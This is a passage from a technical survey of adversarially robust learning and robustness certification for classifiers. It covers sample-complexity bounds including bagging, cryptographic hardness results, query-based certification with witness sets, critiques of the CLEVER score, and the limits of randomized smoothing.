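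The experiments of Schmidt and colleagues are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of new images. Without an attack, it correctly classified about 87% of new images. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

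### Learners that must stay inside the class

The obvious way to learn robustly is to use a robust trainer, which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the sample. A robust trainer is a proper learner because its output always belongs to the class. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote over several members of the class. The distinction matters little in ordinary PAC learning, because a proper learner needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

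Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robustly learning a class of finite VC dimension, unlike ordinary learning, can require a classifier from outside the class. Their counterexample uses 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m inputs, the class contains one classifier that answers "negative" at a single point in each chosen input's perturbation set and "positive" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a negative point. The class has VC dimension 1 because no two points can be labeled in all four ways. If the same classifier is negative at both points, no classifier is negative at exactly one of them. Otherwise, no classifier is negative at both.

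Suppose one classifier is the target and positive examples are drawn from the 2m inputs where it has no hole. The target has zero robust risk, so the distribution is robustly realizable. A proper learner with m examples has seen at most m of these inputs, and it must output a classifier with m holes. It can avoid robust errors on the sample by placing all the holes near inputs it has not seen, but at least half of those inputs occur in the distribution, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones. On average, at least m/2 of the 2m inputs therefore have a hole, so the expected robust risk is at least 25%.

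Montasser and colleagues join one such class for each value of m into a single class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails at every sample size. An improper learner can succeed on the 3m-point example by taking a majority vote over any three different members of the class. The vote is "positive" everywhere because each point is a hole of at most one of them.

They also showed that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. It needs at most on the order of VC × VC*/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. VC* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which the inputs produce every possible combination of answers. For linear classifiers, VC* is about as large as the VC dimension, but for other classes it can reach 2^(VC+1) − 1, which is about two million when the VC dimension is 20.

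### Tolerance

One way to avoid the exponential bound is to give the learner an easier benchmark. In tolerant robust learning, the learner must withstand attacks of radius r, but we compare it with the best classifier in the class at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a simple method that runs the robust trainer once at the larger radius, then labels each input by the majority answer of the resulting classifier within a ball of radius γr around it. The majority vote removes errors that fill only a small part of the ball.

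The number of examples grows linearly with the VC dimension, the input dimension d and log(1/γ). But even with tolerance, there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn.

### Bagging

Two 2026 papers removed the exponential factor without using tolerance. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) used bagging, a heuristic from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. One round on a sample of m examples goes as follows.

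1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t examples of the sample.
3. Run the robust trainer on them and keep the classifier it returns.

After enough rounds, the learner outputs the majority vote of the classifiers. Under robust realizability, the vote's robust risk after training on m examples is at most of order (VC + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. At a fixed confidence, on the order of VC/ε examples are therefore enough for a robust risk of ε.

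Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently obtained the same bound at about the same time with a variant called binomial bagging. It keeps or drops each example by a coin toss, trains on the examples kept, and takes the majority vote over all 2^m possible outcomes of the tosses. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved that without robust realizability, order (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class. Montasser's bound for that case has extra logarithmic factors.

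Both rates match those of ordinary PAC learning up to constant factors. No better rate holds for every perturbation set, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker cannot change anything.

### Counting the mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for binomial bagging starts with m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. They leave out each example in turn, let classifiers trained on subsets of the rest vote, and call the missing example vulnerable if any permitted change to it fools the vote. They prove that at most 60 × VC examples are vulnerable, however large m is.

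When the vote is wrong at a witness, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there. Half of all 2^m subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at this witness. Averaged over all subsets, the classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 witnesses or more. So at least 1/16 of the subsets must give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 witnesses or more, because otherwise the average would be below q/4.

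The next step is to look at the pattern of right and wrong answers that each classifier gives on the q witnesses. A class of finite VC dimension can produce at most (e·q/VC)^VC different patterns on q points when q is at least VC, a standard result known as Sauer's lemma. One particular pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a share

1 / (16·(e·q/VC)^VC)

of all subsets.

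But the robust trainer makes no mistake on any permitted change to an example it has trained on. If a classifier is wrong at a witness, its subset must have left out the corresponding example. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets does that. Combining the two gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(e·q/VC)^VC.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side grows only as a power of q, so q can't be large. With a VC dimension of 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,609, so the inequality fails.

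A fresh example is statistically no different from one that the learner left out, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 60 × VC/m. For straight lines in the plane, which have a VC dimension of 3, about 18,000 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 1%. To get a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the procedure on increasingly long initial segments of the sample and combine the resulting votes in a final vote.

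The calculation doesn't depend on the norm, the radius or the input dimension. It requires only that the attacker can't fool a robustly trained classifier on the examples it was trained on. Voting helps because the classifiers may misclassify different altered versions of a new example. To fool the vote, an attacker needs a single altered input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong.

### How many training runs the vote needs

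Voting over all 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of them can be used instead. Montasser shows that order VC* + ln(1/δ) runs of the robust trainer are enough. The 2019 method needed up to order m^VC runs, and they had to be done one after another, while bagging can do its runs in parallel.

The number of training runs must depend on the dual VC dimension, VC*. For every VC dimension, Montasser constructs classes with VC* = 2^(VC+1) − 1 for which VC* − 1 runs of an ordinary trainer are too few, however many examples the learner has. For some class and distribution of this kind, the robust risk then exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. At a VC dimension of 10, robust learning needs at least 2,047 runs for these classes, while ordinary learning needs only three runs and a majority vote.

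The proof of the lower bound also relies on indistinguishability. Suppose the trainer has returned fewer than VC* classifiers. Montasser's classes are rich enough that some two inputs have opposite correct labels, yet each returned classifier gives both the same label. Because the inputs are randomly relabelled, the learner can't tell which of the two is positive. However it combines the returned classifiers, it has to guess, and the attacker can move examples to these inputs. For the worst classes, then, the exponential requirement has moved from data to computation. Linear classifiers avoid it because their dual VC dimension is small.

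### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The 2026 bounds are consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues because they concern the hardest distribution for a given class, while Schmidt's Gaussian model is an easy one. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, so for the hardest distributions both ordinary and robust learning need a number of examples proportional to d. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d. Both need fewer examples than in the worst case, but the reduction is much larger for ordinary learning.

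Robust learning can also need more data than ordinary learning when the classes are well separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, consider distributions on which some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. The usual method for such data chooses the linear boundary farthest from the training examples. If the gap between the classes is not too small compared with the spread of the data, this method's ordinary error with m training examples is at most of order 1/m, whatever the dimension d. Yet for every learner and every m, one of these distributions gives an expected robust risk of at least order d/m. A learner needs examples close to the edge of the gap to determine exactly where a robust boundary can go.

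Suppose instead that some linear classifier has zero robust risk at a larger radius r + γ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a learner whose robust risk at radius r is then at most of order Δ²/(γ²m), where Δ is the diameter of the data and m is the number of training examples. This bound again does not include the dimension.

| Data, with linear classifiers | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy |
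|---|---|---|
| Hardest robustly realizable distribution | order d/ε | order d/ε |
| Gaussian model, 1% error, fixed r | 1 | order √d, up to a logarithm |
| Large gap, but no room beyond r | order 1/ε | order d/ε |
| Large gap, with fixed extra room γ | order 1/ε | order 1/ε |

An assumption about the data can therefore create a gap between ordinary and robust learning or close it.

### When a learning bound is also a certificate

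A population certificate must give an upper bound on the robust risk. The general theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri guarantees only a robust risk within ε of the best in the hypothesis class, which may itself be high. Suppose the data are uniform on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with one class on each hemisphere, and the attack radius is r = 0.1. The sphere theorem then implies that every classifier has a robust risk of practically 50% or more. A learner that comes within one percentage point of the best classifier meets the guarantee for ε = 0.01, but can still have a robust risk of about 51%.

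Under robust realizability the best possible risk is zero, so the bound becomes a number, such as "at most 1% with 95% confidence". The learning theorem is then a population certificate, but only if the assumption holds, and the assumption concerns the data as well as the hypothesis class. For ℓ2 attacks, it rules out data in which points with different labels overlap or lie less than 2r apart. It also rules out well-separated data that no classifier in the hypothesis class can separate, such as concentric spheres with linear classifiers. "For every distribution" in these theorems means every distribution that satisfies robust realizability.

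An auditor who does not want to rely on the assumption can run the Hoeffding audit on the finished vote, with the same 18,445 fresh examples. For rich classes, the learning bound requires far more. If the VC dimension is ten million, 60 × VC/m drops to 1% only at m = 60 billion examples.

The audit needs an exact verifier for a vote that may involve thousands of classifiers. The learning theorem doesn't require verifying the vote, but it does require exact verification during training, because a robust trainer must check whether any permitted change to a training example causes an error. In practice, engineers use adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst changes that a particular attack can find. If the attack misses some changes, the network may be wrong on altered versions of its own training examples, and the counting proof no longer applies.

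### Enough data, but too much computation

Even when a sample contains all the information a learner needs, there may be no fast way to extract it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) use cryptography to build such a task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a generator that uses a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart. A polynomial-time method that worked without them would violate the quadratic residuosity assumption, which holds that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without the prime factors of N.

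Strings that the generator can produce are so rare that the classes lie far apart, and a very robust classifier exists. Identifying it needs only a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits in the secret. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that reveals the label. An ordinary learner can use that coordinate, but the attacker can overwrite it, which leaves an efficient learner with robust accuracy close to chance.

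Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out a weakness in this construction. The secret primes can be used to check whether a string came straight from the generator, but they give no quick way to recognise such a string after a few of its bits have been flipped, so the robust classifier has to try every nearby string. With 1,000 bits and ten flips, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ strings to try. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a small, fixed number of flips.

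Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can repair flipped bits, solve this problem. Degwekar and colleagues use them to construct tasks that have an efficient classifier able to withstand flips in an eighth of all bits, although no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that beats chance. Their construction also needs only the weakest common assumption in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

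In one such task, a secret key determines a function F whose values look random to anyone without the key. Each example contains a random string x and one more bit, which is F(x) if the label is 0 and the opposite of F(x) if the label is 1. An error-correcting code protects x and this bit, and an extra unprotected bit shows the label. Someone with the key can repair the flipped bits, compute F(x) and compare it with the protected bit to find the label. An efficient learner without the key can learn nothing useful about the label from the protected part.

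A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate classifiers. About 9,200 examples are enough for a robust risk of 1% with 95% confidence, by the formula for finite classes, which also applies to robust risk. A learner with unlimited time could test every key against the sample, but no feasible computer could test all 3 × 10³⁸.

Gourdeau and colleagues use a simpler reduction that starts from any class of rules on bit strings that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. The reduction repeats each input bit 2r + 1 times and appends the correct label as a final bit. The new rule takes the majority of each group of copies and applies the old rule to the results, so r flips never change the true label. The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions therefore agree. Ordinary learning of the new rule is trivial because the last bit is the correct label.

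Suppose the new problem had an efficient robust learner. We could then solve the old problem by converting its labelled examples and training the learner on them. To classify a new input, we would repeat its bits and append a 0. The resulting string is either a natural example or one bit flip away from one, so a robust classifier would usually label it correctly. This would give an efficient learner for the hard class, which contradicts the assumption that the class has none.

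All of these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that photographs resemble them. They prove a converse, that if an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, then one-way functions exist, and under some further natural conditions so does a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if image classification produced cryptography. But their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single efficient attack that reduces every efficient learner to chance, so the converse doesn't cover tasks where efficient learners get stuck at a robust accuracy of, say, 70%.

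### Hardness assumptions after 2026

Some other lower bounds on computing time are no longer supported because their proofs relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))), apart from a polynomial factor, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also with a computer-checked proof.

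One affected result, in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), concerns proper learners of linear classifiers whose ordinary error must stay within a constant factor of the lowest robust risk at ℓ2 radius γ. Assuming the hypothesis, their computing time must grow almost like 2^(1/γ²). For ℓ∞ attacks, *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) derives a similar bound, in which the exponent of d grows like 1/γ². It assumes a stronger hypothesis, that even approximate solutions to 3-SAT take exponential time. The new algorithms refute that too, since they solve 3-SAT exactly. Both papers also give learners with nearly matching running times, which still work, but the reason to believe that much faster learners are impossible is gone.

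The new 3-SAT algorithms are less of a threat to the cryptographic results, which require only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. These algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time, so one-way functions can still exist, although nobody has proved that they do. The reduction by Gourdeau and colleagues is at least as safe, because if one-way functions exist, some efficiently computable rules are hard to learn.

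The quadratic residuosity assumption is more vulnerable. A polynomial-time method for factoring would refute it, and a large enough quantum computer could run one. Factoring particular numbers, however large, would not refute it, because the assumption concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of N. If the assumption were refuted, the construction of Bubeck and colleagues would fail, but the one based on one-way functions would not.

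## Certifying a classifier that can only be queried

The Hoeffding audit needs an exact verifier, which reads the classifier's weights. A company that rents a classifier over the internet can't see the weights and can only submit inputs and read the labels returned. It may also have good reason not to trust the seller's claims about the classifier's robustness.

Ashtiani and colleagues study what an outside certifier can establish by querying a classifier. The certifier has m examples from the user's own distribution and can query the classifier's label at any point. They know which changes an attacker can make and which class of classifiers this one belongs to, but not which member of the class it is. They must estimate the robust risk to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ashtiani and colleagues call a class certifiable if numbers of examples and queries that depend only on ε and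 δ are enough for every distribution and every classifier in the class.

A certifier can easily estimate ordinary error, using one query per example. Vulnerability is harder to estimate because a perturbation set usually contains infinitely many points, and the certifier can query only some of them.

### Diamonds, discs and a little tolerance

Ashtiani and colleagues work through four cases in the plane. In three of them, the classifier is a half-plane, which labels points on one side of a straight line positive and points on the other side negative.

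If the attacker makes ℓ1 changes, the perturbation set is a diamond, and querying its four corners is enough to determine whether an example is robust. If all four corners have the example's label, so does every point in the diamond, because the decision boundary is a straight line and the segment between two points on one side of a line stays on that side. The audit with 18,445 examples then takes 73,780 queries. In d dimensions the diamond has 2d corners, which is 6,144 for a small colour image. The ℓ∞ cube has 2^d corners, which is far too many to query for an image of that size.

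With ℓ2 changes, the perturbation set is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues put all the data at the origin, with the label "positive". Let r = 1, and describe each half-plane by (a, b), so that the classifier answers "positive" where ax + by + 1 > 0. Its boundary is 1/√(a² + b²) from the origin, so the origin is safe when (a, b) lies inside the unit circle and vulnerable when it lies outside.

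A query at (x, y) reveals on which side of a straight line the hidden point (a, b) lies. The certifier has to determine from such queries whether the point is inside a circle. Finitely many lines cut the circle into finitely many arcs, and an opponent can always answer so that some arc remains consistent with the answers. When the certifier stops, a point just inside the circle near that arc and a point just outside it both fit all the answers. The classifier defined by one of these points has robust risk 0 and the classifier defined by the other has robust risk 1, so the certifier's verdict is wrong for one of them.

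The same picture shows why the diamond is easy. Its safe values of (a, b) form a square, and each of the square's four sides is the line for one corner query.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove the disc result only for deterministic certifiers, but random queries would not help. Suppose the boundary has a random direction and its distance from the origin is either slightly more or slightly less than 1. With a fixed budget of queries, the certifier will almost never query a point between the two possible boundaries.

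The problem disappears if the certifier is allowed a small tolerance in the radius. In tolerant certification, as Ashtiani and colleagues call it, the estimate may fall anywhere between the robust risk at radius r and the robust risk at (1 + γ)r, give or take ε. The certifier draws a regular polygon that encloses the disc of radius r and fits inside the disc of radius (1 + γ)r, then queries its vertices. If every vertex has the right label, the smaller disc is safe; otherwise, an attacker with the larger radius succeeds. A tolerance of 10% requires 8 vertices, 1% requires 23 and 0.01% requires 223.

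This method is impractical in high dimensions because at 1% tolerance and d = 3,072, the polytope that replaces the polygon has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ vertices. For half-spaces, a certifier can use far fewer queries by choosing each one based on the earlier answers, closing in on d boundary points and computing the boundary from them.

Tolerance doesn't help in the fourth case either. Each classifier in the class labels a single point p "positive" and every other point "negative". The VC dimension is 1, since no classifier is positive at two points. Suppose again that all the data sit at one point, this time with the label "negative", and that every query so far has returned "negative". Then p could still be an unqueried point in the inner disc, which would make the robust risk 1 at both radii, or a point far outside the outer disc, which would make it 0 at both. If p is random, the certifier has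 zero probability of hitting it with finitely many queries.

A digital image has only finitely many altered versions, so a finite number of queries could certify a classifier on it, but that number is too large to be feasible. If each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, a 32 × 32 colour image has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, or nearly 10^3,780.

### Witness sets

Unlike the disc, the diamond has a witness set. Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set for an input x as a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether x lies in the margin area. The diamond's four corners and centre are an example. If every input has a witness set of bounded size, the certifier can query that set for each example to obtain an exact verdict without an exact verifier, then average the verdicts as in the Hoeffding audit.

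Ashtiani and colleagues also give a condition under which finite witness sets exist. Each classifier in the class that is not robust at x gives a different label from the one at x in some region of the perturbation set. If every such region contains one of a finite number of them, then one query in each of those few is enough. Any half-plane that overlaps the diamond contains a corner, so querying the corners is enough. A half-plane can cut an arbitrarily thin sliver off a disc anywhere along its edge, so any finite set of points misses some sliver.

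If an attacker uses a list of queries fixed in advance and finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, that list is a witness set, because the attacker's failure proves that the input is safe. In 2020 Ashtiani and colleagues used this link between attacks and certification to bound the number of examples that robust learning needs when such attacks need few queries. The bagging theorems of 2026 give a better bound without any condition on the attacker.

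### Better data or a more regular classifier?

In both impossibility proofs, all the data sit at one point and the certifier knows where it is, so a further assumption about the data would not restore certification. Certification fails because the certifier doesn't know how the classifier behaves between the points they query.

An assumption about the data can still limit the error in these two cases. If, for every straight line, few inputs lie at a distance close to r from it, the robust risks at r and at (1 + γ)r are nearly equal, and the tolerant estimate is accurate. If a classifier is positive only at a single point p, an attacker can change its output only on inputs within r of p. When no disc of radius r holds more than 1% of the data, the attacker can therefore add at most one percentage point to the ordinary error.

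A slightly different class shows that this does not work in general. For each way of shifting a square grid with spacing r, the class contains a classifier that answers "positive" only on the grid points. It also contains the classifier that always answers "negative". The VC dimension is still 1. Every point of the plane lies within 0.71r of some grid point, so if the correct label is always "negative", each grid classifier has robust risk 1 under every distribution, while the constant classifier has robust risk 0. If the grid's shift is random, finitely many queries will miss the grid with probability 1, and every answer will be "negative", just as it would be for the constant classifier. Neither tolerance nor any assumption about where the inputs lie can help here.

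Certification by queries therefore requires assuming that the classifier is regular enough for the label at one point to reveal something about the points around it. A finite VC dimension does not guarantee this. One assumption that does is that if a different label occurs in the perturbation set, it fills a ball of radius r/10 within that set. Fewer than 200 queries per example then suffice in the plane, but more than 10^2,900 are needed in 3,072 dimensions, so certification is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the original classifier with a vote over noisy queries and certifies the vote, which is regular by construction.

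### Refuting a certificate and confirming one

A per-input certificate guarantees the same label for every point in a perturbation set. One query that returns a different label refutes it, but even a million queries that return the same label don't prove it, because the points not queried could still have a different label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts this with a claim such as "90% accuracy under attack". A single adversarial example does not contradict that claim, because the claim already allows for failures.

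A population certificate allows some failures, but enough of them refute it. Suppose someone claims a robust risk of at most 1%, and an attack succeeds on 30 of 1,000 fresh examples. The claim is almost certainly false, because a risk of 1% would produce that many failures less than one time in a million. If the attack succeeds on none of the examples, the claim may still be false, because a better attack might succeed.

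*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an attack algorithm can be an imperfect substitute for an oracle that checks whether a classifier agrees with the true rule throughout a region. A successful attack supplies a counterexample, as the oracle would, but a failed attack does not show that none exists.

Finding counterexamples can take many queries too. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the data distribution, the true rule and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. In one task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments, and the classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training example. To produce a fixed share of all possible adversarial examples, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training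 examples, because each training example shapes the boundary only nearby. However, this attacker has to succeed across the whole distribution, which is much more than refuting one certificate requires.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If each test independently exposes a failure with probability p, the probability that m tests all miss it is (1 − p)^m. When p is one in a million, 100,000 tests will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and it takes about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

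How much this matters depends on whether vulnerable inputs are rare or harmful changes to a given input are rare. If one natural input in a million is vulnerable, the robust risk is one in a million, and missing that input hardly affects a population certificate. But if harmful changes to a given input are rare, that doesn't protect it from an attacker who searches for them. Suppose a flat boundary passes halfway between the centre of an ℓ2 ball and its edge. In 3,072 dimensions, less than one part in 10¹⁹¹ of the ball lies beyond the boundary, so random tests will practically never land there, but an attacker who can see the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, can get there in one step.

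*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves related lower bounds for testing AI systems in general, when unsafe behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in tests but common in use.

### CLEVER and the staircase

The CLEVER score is a practical example of inferring a guarantee from finitely many points, and the certified accuracies of the Gaussian-mixture classifier depend on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score for networks too large to verify.

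Suppose the predicted class leads another class by a score of M at some input, and a change of length t reduces the lead by at most L·t. The other class then can't overtake it within a distance of M/L. The smallest valid L is the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the lead anywhere in a ball around the input. CLEVER estimates this constant by sampling. In the experiments, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. Under fairly general conditions, the maximums of large batches of a bounded quantity follow a distribution with a finite upper end. CLEVER fits such a distribution to the 500 maximums and uses its upper end as the estimate of L.

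Slopes are more informative than labels, but CLEVER still examines only finitely many points, and Weng and colleagues' results include cases where the score was wrong. On 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the attacker's target class, the ℓ2 score for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, was larger than the size of a change that fooled the network. For two other networks, this happened on at most 4% of the images. Weng and colleagues report that the excess was fairly small, and they present the score as an estimate of a lower bound.

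Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample takes an ordinary, fragile network and adds a first layer that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network works as before, apart from a small loss of precision, and an attacker can still fool it. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every slope that CLEVER samples is zero, and the network looks perfectly robust.

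CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. For an image with 3,072 values, CLEVER's 512,000 sample points have about 1.6 billion coordinates in total. If the ramps take up one part in 100 billion of each step, there is a 98% chance that none of these coordinates falls on a ramp. The estimated slope is then zero and the score reaches its maximum of 5, even though the true Lipschitz constant is enormous. Goodfellow adds that rounding errors can flatten slopes in a similar way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

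*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an input. A designer who knows about the staircase can compute slopes as if that layer passed its input through unchanged. The paper tests this on an ImageNet network with a layer that rounds colours to 3 bits. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.26 with the rounding and 0.36 without it, so the rounding did not inflate the score. This answers the objection for a layer the designer knows about, but it doesn't help an outside certifier. It also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, since a trained network may have steep places that nobody intended.

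*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that guarantees its results, and finds that CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant are about 1% too low on average. At one point in one network's training, however, CLEVER returned about 127, although its estimates at all other points were below 4. Only comparison with the guaranteed method could show that this value was wrong.

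Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, found larger errors. On small networks that tell ones from sevens in MNIST, CLEVER's estimate was 37% below the exact constant on average. An estimate that is 37% too low makes the certified radius 59% too large. On networks trained on synthetic data, the estimate was 28% too high.

The same comparison includes methods that derive a guaranteed upper bound from the weights. On the MNIST networks, one method's bound was 39% above the exact constant and took about a quarter of a second to compute, compared with 20 seconds for CLEVER. The radius it certifies is valid, though 28% smaller than the exact constant would allow. On the synthetic networks, its bound was more than four times the exact constant, which reduces the certified radius to about a fifth of what the exact constant would allow.

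## Limits on certificates computed from random noise or smoothness

CLEVER fails when a classifier has steep places that the sample points miss. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The noise limits how fast the vote can change, however erratic the original classifier is.

### The vote and its radius

To classify an input x, the system makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The original classifier, or base classifier, labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Write p for the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if p is above 1/2, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

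σΦ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. If p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

When an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The certificate uses only the fact that the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the old cloud, so it must hold for the worst classifier that fits this fact. That classifier gives the winning label to the points whose probability density falls by the largest factor after the move. With Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so the worst classifier's boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction. It gives the winning label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the new cloud, which falls to 1/2 at r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

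This proof does not use the distribution of the inputs. The only randomness is the noise, whose distribution is known exactly because the certifier generates it. The base classifier can be anything, even one of the grid classifiers that no finite number of queries can certify. A noisy copy of an input almost never lands on a grid point, so smoothing turns such a classifier into the constant classifier.

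The data matter because the base classifier has to recognise noisy inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that this noise level can certify in practice. A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on such noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise.

### What a finite number of votes can prove

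Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network. The usual procedure takes 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then a fresh and larger set of n copies to find a lower confidence bound on p. The best possible outcome is a unanimous vote. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have a probability below 0.1%, so with 99.9% confidence p is at least that large. This puts a ceiling on the radius:

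| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
| 24 million | 0.9999997 | 5σ |
| 7 billion | 0.999999999 | 6σ |

The ceiling applies even to a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite. Raising σ lifts the ceiling but makes the inputs noisier. Raising the number of votes, n, hardly lifts it and takes more computing time. In 2019, the 100,000 votes for one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Jung and Szyller still used the same rule in November 2026, with 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25. These settings limit the radius to about 0.8.

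The guarantee applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed system can use only a finite number. Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may then be able to bring the vote near a tie and make the system abstain most of the time. In some applications, this could be as harmful as a wrong answer.

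### The cost of dimension for ℓ∞ attacks

The dimension d matters when the attacker can change every pixel value a little, even though the formula for the radius does not contain it. With a budget of 8/255 per value, the corners of the perturbation set lie at an ℓ2 distance of (8/255)·√d, which is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for ImageNet. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that distance requires σ to be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for ImageNet, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the winning label gets 99% of the votes, σ must be at least 0.75 and 5.2, respectively.

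Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Later results on this question use the ℓq norm, which is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the changes' sizes. The ℓ2 norm is the case q = 2, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as q grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that for q above 2 every kind of noise has to grow with dimension. Suppose a noise distribution comes with the guarantee that, for every base classifier, the answer is stable within ℓq radius r whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than a share g of the votes. Then the variance of the noise, averaged over the pixel values, is at least

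(r²·d^(1−2/q)/800) · (1−g)/g².

For ℓ∞ attacks, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels, so the noise cannot be concentrated in a few unimportant ones.

The proof starts by comparing the noise distribution with a shifted copy of it. If a permitted shift made the two easy to tell apart, a base classifier could label each point by the distribution it probably came from, and the shift would change the vote. The noise must therefore be wide relative to the shift's length in the direction of every permitted shift. The ℓq ball contains at least d/2 mutually orthogonal shifts, each with an ℓ2 length of about r·d^(1/2−1/q), and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the widths they require add up.

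The bound's rate of growth with dimension is more informative than its constant. For ImageNet, a budget of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the bound requires a root-mean-square noise of only 0.6, while Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out noise that is much better than Gaussian by a constant factor, but the required noise grows with dimension whatever distribution is used.

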